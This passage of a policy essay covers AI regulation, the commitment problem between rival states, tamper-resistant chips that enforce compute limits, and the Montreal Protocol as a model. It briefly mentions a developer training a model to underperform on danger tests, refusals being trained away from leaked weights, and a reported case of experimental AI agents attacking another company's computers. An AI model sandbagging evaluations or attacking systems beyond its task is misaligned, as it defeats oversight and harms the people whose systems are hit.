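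In October Sacks objected that a draft federal bill written by Anthropic defined frontier models by a threshold of 10²⁵ operations and would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A computing threshold alone could do that as computing power gets cheaper. The framework BestHub summarises has a second condition, AI revenue above $500 million or research spending above $1 billion, which would exempt most startups. Sacks's criticism would be fair if the bill left out that condition.

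Exempting small companies also has a drawback, because VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and alter. Anthropic might benefit from rules that burden its competitors, but having to wait before using its best models would burden it more than a startup that has no such models. Sacks himself would leave safety to the developers, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, but this does not help a careful company whose rival would exploit its caution.

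Another dispute is over whether federal law should preempt, or override, state AI laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. In 2025 some members of Congress tried to block state AI laws without replacing them with a federal law, and that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Supporters of preemption argue that a company should not have to follow many sets of rules. California has partly addressed this concern by letting its officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting standard in place of its own.

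Amodei opposed the 2025 attempt to preempt state AI laws and wants any federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states can exceed. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the new rules. Mowshowitz agrees on both points, but would accept preemption on matters such as deepfakes and content labels.

Keeping the state laws would also make the commitment harder to undo. Suppose each legislature, including Congress, has a 20% chance of repealing its law within a few years. If the states decide independently, the chance that California, New York and Illinois all repeal theirs is less than 1%. If a single federal law replaced the state laws, the chance of having no law left would be 20%.

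Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI regulation a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a vetoed bill would need many Republican votes to become law.

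## Commitments between states and the use of AI chips to enforce them

An American law could make every American developer wait, but it would have no force in China. The two governments could sign a treaty, but no court could force them to comply. Each would comply only while it expected to lose more than it gained by breaking the treaty, and a lead in AI could outweigh those losses.

### Why states may reject a deal they both prefer

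War destroys things the two sides could have divided, so there is usually some peaceful deal that both would prefer. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why states sometimes fight anyway. One reason is that they bluff about their strength and misjudge each other. But they can also fight when neither is hiding anything. If one state is about to become much stronger, it will later have reason to demand more than it agreed to, and the other may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Fearon called this a commitment problem.

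Suppose state A is about to gain a large lead in AI over state B. They have benefits worth 100 to divide now and 300 in later years. If they fight now, each has a 50% chance of taking everything. Each loses 20 in any war, whoever wins. Once A has its lead, B's chance of winning a war falls to 10%, so B could expect only 10 from fighting later, and A would have no reason to offer it more.

| | A's total | B's total |
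|---|---|---|
| War now | 180 | 180 |
| Equal division now and later | 200 | 200 |
| Equal division now, then A uses its lead | 340 | 60 |
| B gets everything now, then A uses its lead | 290 | 110 |

Both states prefer an equal division to war, but B can foresee that A will not stick to it. Even if A gave up everything today, B would end with 110, less than it expects from war, so B attacks. Spain's solar investors also faced a partner whose position would improve later, but they could at least decline to invest.

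One remedy is to limit A's lead. If B would still have a one-in-three chance of winning a later war, it could expect 80 from fighting then. If B also received all of today's 100, its total would be 180, the same as from attacking now. The other is to let A have its lead but bind how A uses it. A would gain an extra 140 by breaking the equal division, so the penalty would have to be more than 140.

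### Chips that hold their owners to a promise

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to limit what states do with the chips that train AI models. Each chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which would check everything going in and out. The owner could use this processor only to prove to others how the chip had been used, or also to block any work that broke a rule.

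The proposal includes a kind of commitment device in which the owners choose the rules themselves:

1. A government or company sets a rule for its own chips and a period during which the rule will apply. It might rule out any training run above 10²⁶ operations for twelve months.
2. The guarantee processor enforces the rule until the period ends, and even the owner cannot remove it.
3. The processor sends other governments a signed message confirming the commitment. The secret key for the signature never leaves the enclosure.
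4. The other governments put the same rule on their own chips.
5. Everyone renews some time before the period ends.

Renewing commitments early warns other governments if one of them plans to leave. If commitments last twelve months and everyone renews after nine, a government that intends to leave has to reveal this three months before its old commitment expires.

The fourth step doesn't settle who goes first. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the parties take turns, each binding some of its chips. If each binds a tenth per turn, the first mover puts only a tenth of its chips at risk before it learns whether the other side will follow.

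A large training run uses thousands of chips, so no single chip can measure the size of the whole run. Each guarantee processor would attach a signed record to its results showing how much computation had gone into them. If three groups of chips contributed 2 × 10²⁵, 3 × 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁵ operations, the total would be 9 × 10²⁵. The message to other governments could contain only the fact that the run was below 10²⁶ operations, which would protect the developer's technical secrets.

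Proving that no secret run happened requires accounting for all the available computing power. Suppose a data center could have done 100 units of work in a month. If the records show that it used 60 units to serve customers and 25 for weather simulations, and that the chips that could have done the other 15 stood idle, no capacity is left for a secret run.

Petrie and colleagues also estimate that an agreement of this kind would be stable when a state that cheated would have at most a 75% chance of winning the race that followed, the race would carry at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and winning would be no more than about 1.5 times as good as keeping the agreement.

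A simple calculation gives similar limits. It values the agreement at 1, winning at 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe at 0. If a cheating state has a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe and, if it does, a 75% chance of winning, cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1, so the state gains almost nothing by it. If slow detection raised the chance of winning to 90%, cheating would be worth about 1.2. A government that valued winning at 3 would cheat even with a 40% chance of winning, so the agreement depends on leaders not valuing dominance too highly.

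### What the chips must withstand

A chip's owner may have the most reason to break into it, and may be a state with skilled engineers and plenty of time. If sensors detected tampering, the device would wipe its secret keys and could no longer sign messages. It could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the AI chip permanently. Engineers would keep this tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so nobody could trigger it remotely.

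Foreign governments would also worry about the manufacturer, which could hide a back door in the design. They would want to read the designs and software, take sample chips apart and monitor the factories. They would also need a register of powerful chips, because a state could otherwise fill a secret data center with chips that lack the enforcement mechanism.

No finished system of this kind exists. Petrie and colleagues expect that strong physical protection and methods for verifying complex work could take several years to develop. Commercial chips already have some features for encrypting data and proving what software they run, but in early 2025 these did not cover work spread over several AI chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers software and firmware changes, additions to existing hardware, and new chips. A first version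 might rely on locks, seals, cameras and modified network cards.

Some of the gaps come from outside the hardware. A rule against dangerous models needs a reliable automatic test for danger, but a developer might train its model to underperform on the test. The chips also cannot detect what people will do with the results. A search for software flaws looks the same whether the owner plans to repair them or exploit them. A developer could also split a large system into several models that each stay below the limit, though the system would probably perform worse.

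Even chips that worked perfectly would not bind a state forever if it could manufacture its own, because it could gradually leave the agreement by producing chips without guarantee processors.

### Promising not to use a lead

*Demonstrating Restraint* takes the other approach and examines how the United States could commit to limits on how it would use a lead in AI. The aim is to convince rivals that the country would not threaten their survival even if it could, so that they do not attack first. The paper leaves open whether AI could ever make one country so dominant, but fear of this could be enough to cause a war.

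Its model can be illustrated with a case in which each side would lose 10 in a preventive conflict. If the United States later overrides its rival, the rival loses 50. An aggressive American government would gain 40 from doing so, while a restrained one would gain nothing. The rival does not know which kind of government it faces.

Spending money in advance does not show the rival whether a government is restrained or aggressive, because an aggressive government can match anything a restrained one spends. A restrained government would pay up to 10 to avoid the conflict, but an aggressive one would pay up to 50, because peace also gives it the chance to gain 40 later. In the closure game, by contrast, the strict regulator would spend more than the lenient one.

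A penalty for breaking the promise would work if it exceeded 40, but it would have to stay that high after the United States had become far more powerful. Voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other states might no longer be able to retaliate.

American intentions could also change. In this example, the rival holds back if it thinks the chance that the United States will override it is below 20%, since 20% of 50 is 10. If each new administration has a 10% chance of being aggressive, the risk is 19% over two administrations and 27% over three. A rival that trusts the current president might therefore still attack if it expected the lead to last long enough.

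The paper's conclusions are more hopeful when there is uncertainty. Rivals may doubt that AI can give such an advantage, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it against them. If a rival considers each of these 50% likely and independent of the others, the chance of all three is 12.5%, which is below the threshold. Fairly modest reassurance might then be enough, though a government that plans for the worst may not reason this way.

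Some of the proposed measures rely on ordinary politics. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, and could end the exception that lets the most secret weapons programs report to only a few of its members. Each measure would constrain a president somewhat, but a determined one could probably get around it.

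The more speculative measures would bind states more tightly. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Unlike a cash deposit, the chips would never have to be returned, so there would be no date after which the United States could cheat without risking them. Another option is weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack, but both sides would have reason to look for ways to fool their sensors.

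A third possibility is an automatic penalty. *Demonstrating Restraint* compares such a penalty to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this provision in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned a month later. Russia and China rejected the sanctions' return as invalid, so even an automatic penalty needed other states to carry it out.

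### Guarantees that have to outlast the model

The strongest promise would be to build AI systems that could not or would not help override another country. But developers cannot yet make models refuse requests reliably, and someone with access to a model's weights can cheaply train the refusals away. Even a model that refused to design weapons might help invent a technology that the military could then use without the model.

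AI systems also help to build their successors, so a guarantee for one model gives little assurance if that model can help to create another without it. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that each model could refuse to work on a successor unless the successor had the same guarantee. But the guarantee would have to pass from each model to the next. If the probability of that is 95% each time, the chance that the guarantee lasts through ten successors is only about 60%.

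Making the guarantee more durable creates a different danger, because it would deliberately make a model's goals harder to change. Developers want to be able to change those goals if they discover a mistake. The same technique could also preserve a badly chosen or malicious principle. Careful developers may therefore not want to install the guarantee that would best reassure a rival.

### The Montreal Protocol

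States have sometimes made demanding agreements work without a court to enforce them. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to phase out gases that were destroying the ozone layer, including the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined, and members have eliminated almost all production of the gases the protocol originally covered.

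The treaty bans members from trading in these gases with countries outside it, unless those countries can show that they comply anyway. It also restricts trade in some products that contain the gases. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that these measures made joining attractive once enough other countries had joined.

Suppose a country saves 3 by staying out of a treaty but loses 1 for each member that stops trading with it. With two members, it still gains 1 by staying out. With four, it gains 1 by joining, and the incentive grows as others join. The Montreal Protocol dealt with the early stage, when staying out is still better, by taking effect only after at least eleven states had ratified it and those states together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. This made each state's commitment conditional on a trigger that anyone could check. Richer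 countries also paid poorer ones to switch away from the chemicals.

| | Montreal Protocol | An AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a breach | Scientists can measure the gases in the air | A secret training run leaves no comparable trace |
| What a cheater gains | Cheaper chemicals | Possibly a lasting advantage over the other members |
| Alternatives | Industry developed substitutes | Developers know no equally capable and reliably safe substitute |
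| Penalty for staying out | Loss of trade with members | Loss of access to chips, for countries that cannot make them |

In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned gas, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. The other members could tolerate the late discovery because illegal refrigerants did not give China power over them. A state that discovered an AI breach several years late might be unable to respond.

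Trade restrictions are the feature that an AI agreement could most easily copy, because few countries can make advanced chips or the equipment for producing them. But the United States already restricts sales of both to China, so it cannot threaten to impose those restrictions as a penalty. It could offer to relax them in return for compliance, at the risk of helping a rival that later broke the agreement.

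### The case against relying on verification

In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) compares AI with past arms control on eight dimensions and judges AI harder to coordinate on most of them. Dasdan also ranks the governance of transformative AI as worse than climate change or nuclear weapons in an index of coordination problems, and cites the war in Ukraine, where both sides rapidly expanded their use of drones despite international talks about such weapons.

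The index depends on Dasdan's own ratings, and two countries already at war are a poor guide to countries trying to avoid war. The argument also assumes a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, good verification could be enough without heavy penalties.

But inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal things that help an enemy, as Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Guarantee processors are meant to solve this by revealing only whether an owner has followed a rule. Governments would have to trust the processors first, however, and the states that most need them are the least likely to trust each other's hardware.

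Verification does not have to find every chip. If a state hid 5% of its computing power, a training run that took three months on all its chips would take five years on the hidden ones. Improvements in algorithms would shorten that delay. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the state could wait a year and a half, start the run and finish it within about another year, so inspectors would have roughly two and a half years to find the hidden chips. The agreement would also have to lower its limit on computing power as algorithms improved.

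### The risk of locking in bad rules

An international system for controlling AI chips could also enforce a mistaken rule or help governments control their citizens. Petrie and colleagues accept that the potential for abuse would be significant. They suggest requiring several major states to approve every rule, so that no single state could use the system for its own political ends. The chips could instead just report on compliance, leaving punishment to governments.

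Permanent protections are harder to provide. A basic set of permitted uses that no government could remove would work like a bill of rights for computing, but engineers might be unable to fix loopholes in it. The original idea for the chips included permanent limits on what future rules could contain. According to the 2025 proposal, such limits are probably not feasible, at least in early versions.

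Fixed periods are a reasonable compromise. Under a twelve-month commitment, a bad rule lasts at most a year after its last renewal. The parties could also include an escape clause that releases a chip early if every state relying on the commitment agrees. Unlike the release in Schelling's house example, this one would have to come from the states the promise protects. Those states might still sell their agreement at the expense of countries outside the deal.

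The Montreal Protocol is another model, because two-thirds of its members can vote to speed up the phase-out of gases it already covers, and the change then binds everyone. This has helped keep the treaty in line with the science. The United States and China would probably both insist on a veto over rules for AI chips. That would protect them from each other but make outdated rules hard to replace.

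### Steps taken in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that no company or country wanted to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools a slowdown would need, though they did not ask for a slowdown itself. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so people with influence over the pace of AI development were admitting that they lacked a way to control it.

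In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), his September essay calling for a slowdown, Amodei also urged Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. An editorial in a Chinese state-backed newspaper claimed that the real purpose was to hold back China's AI, according to the Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). This reaction shows how hard it is to present a joint slowdown and export controls as parts of one plan. A proposal that both sides slow down while only one loses access to chips can look to Beijing like an attempt to keep a lead.

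Two weeks later, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also established a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives November as the date of the next round. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) reports that Xi stressed that AI must remain under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity.

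The channel does not limit either country's AI development, and the published statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), set no penalty for staying silent. The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's experimental agents attacked Chinese computers, as OpenAI's attacked Hugging Face in July, the US government could quickly explain that it had not ordered the attack. The Chinese government would be more likely to believe this if earlier reports through the channel had been honest.

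In his November essay, Amodei welcomed the channel but called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. On December 7, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a pause as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. Amodei also warned against the United States delaying on its own.

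These positions are compatible if he thinks nobody can verify such a freeze yet. His support would then require nothing of Anthropic for now, because the condition cannot be met. It would become a more demanding promise if governments developed the tools requested in the July letter, especially if he had agreed beforehand on who would decide whether those tools were good enough.
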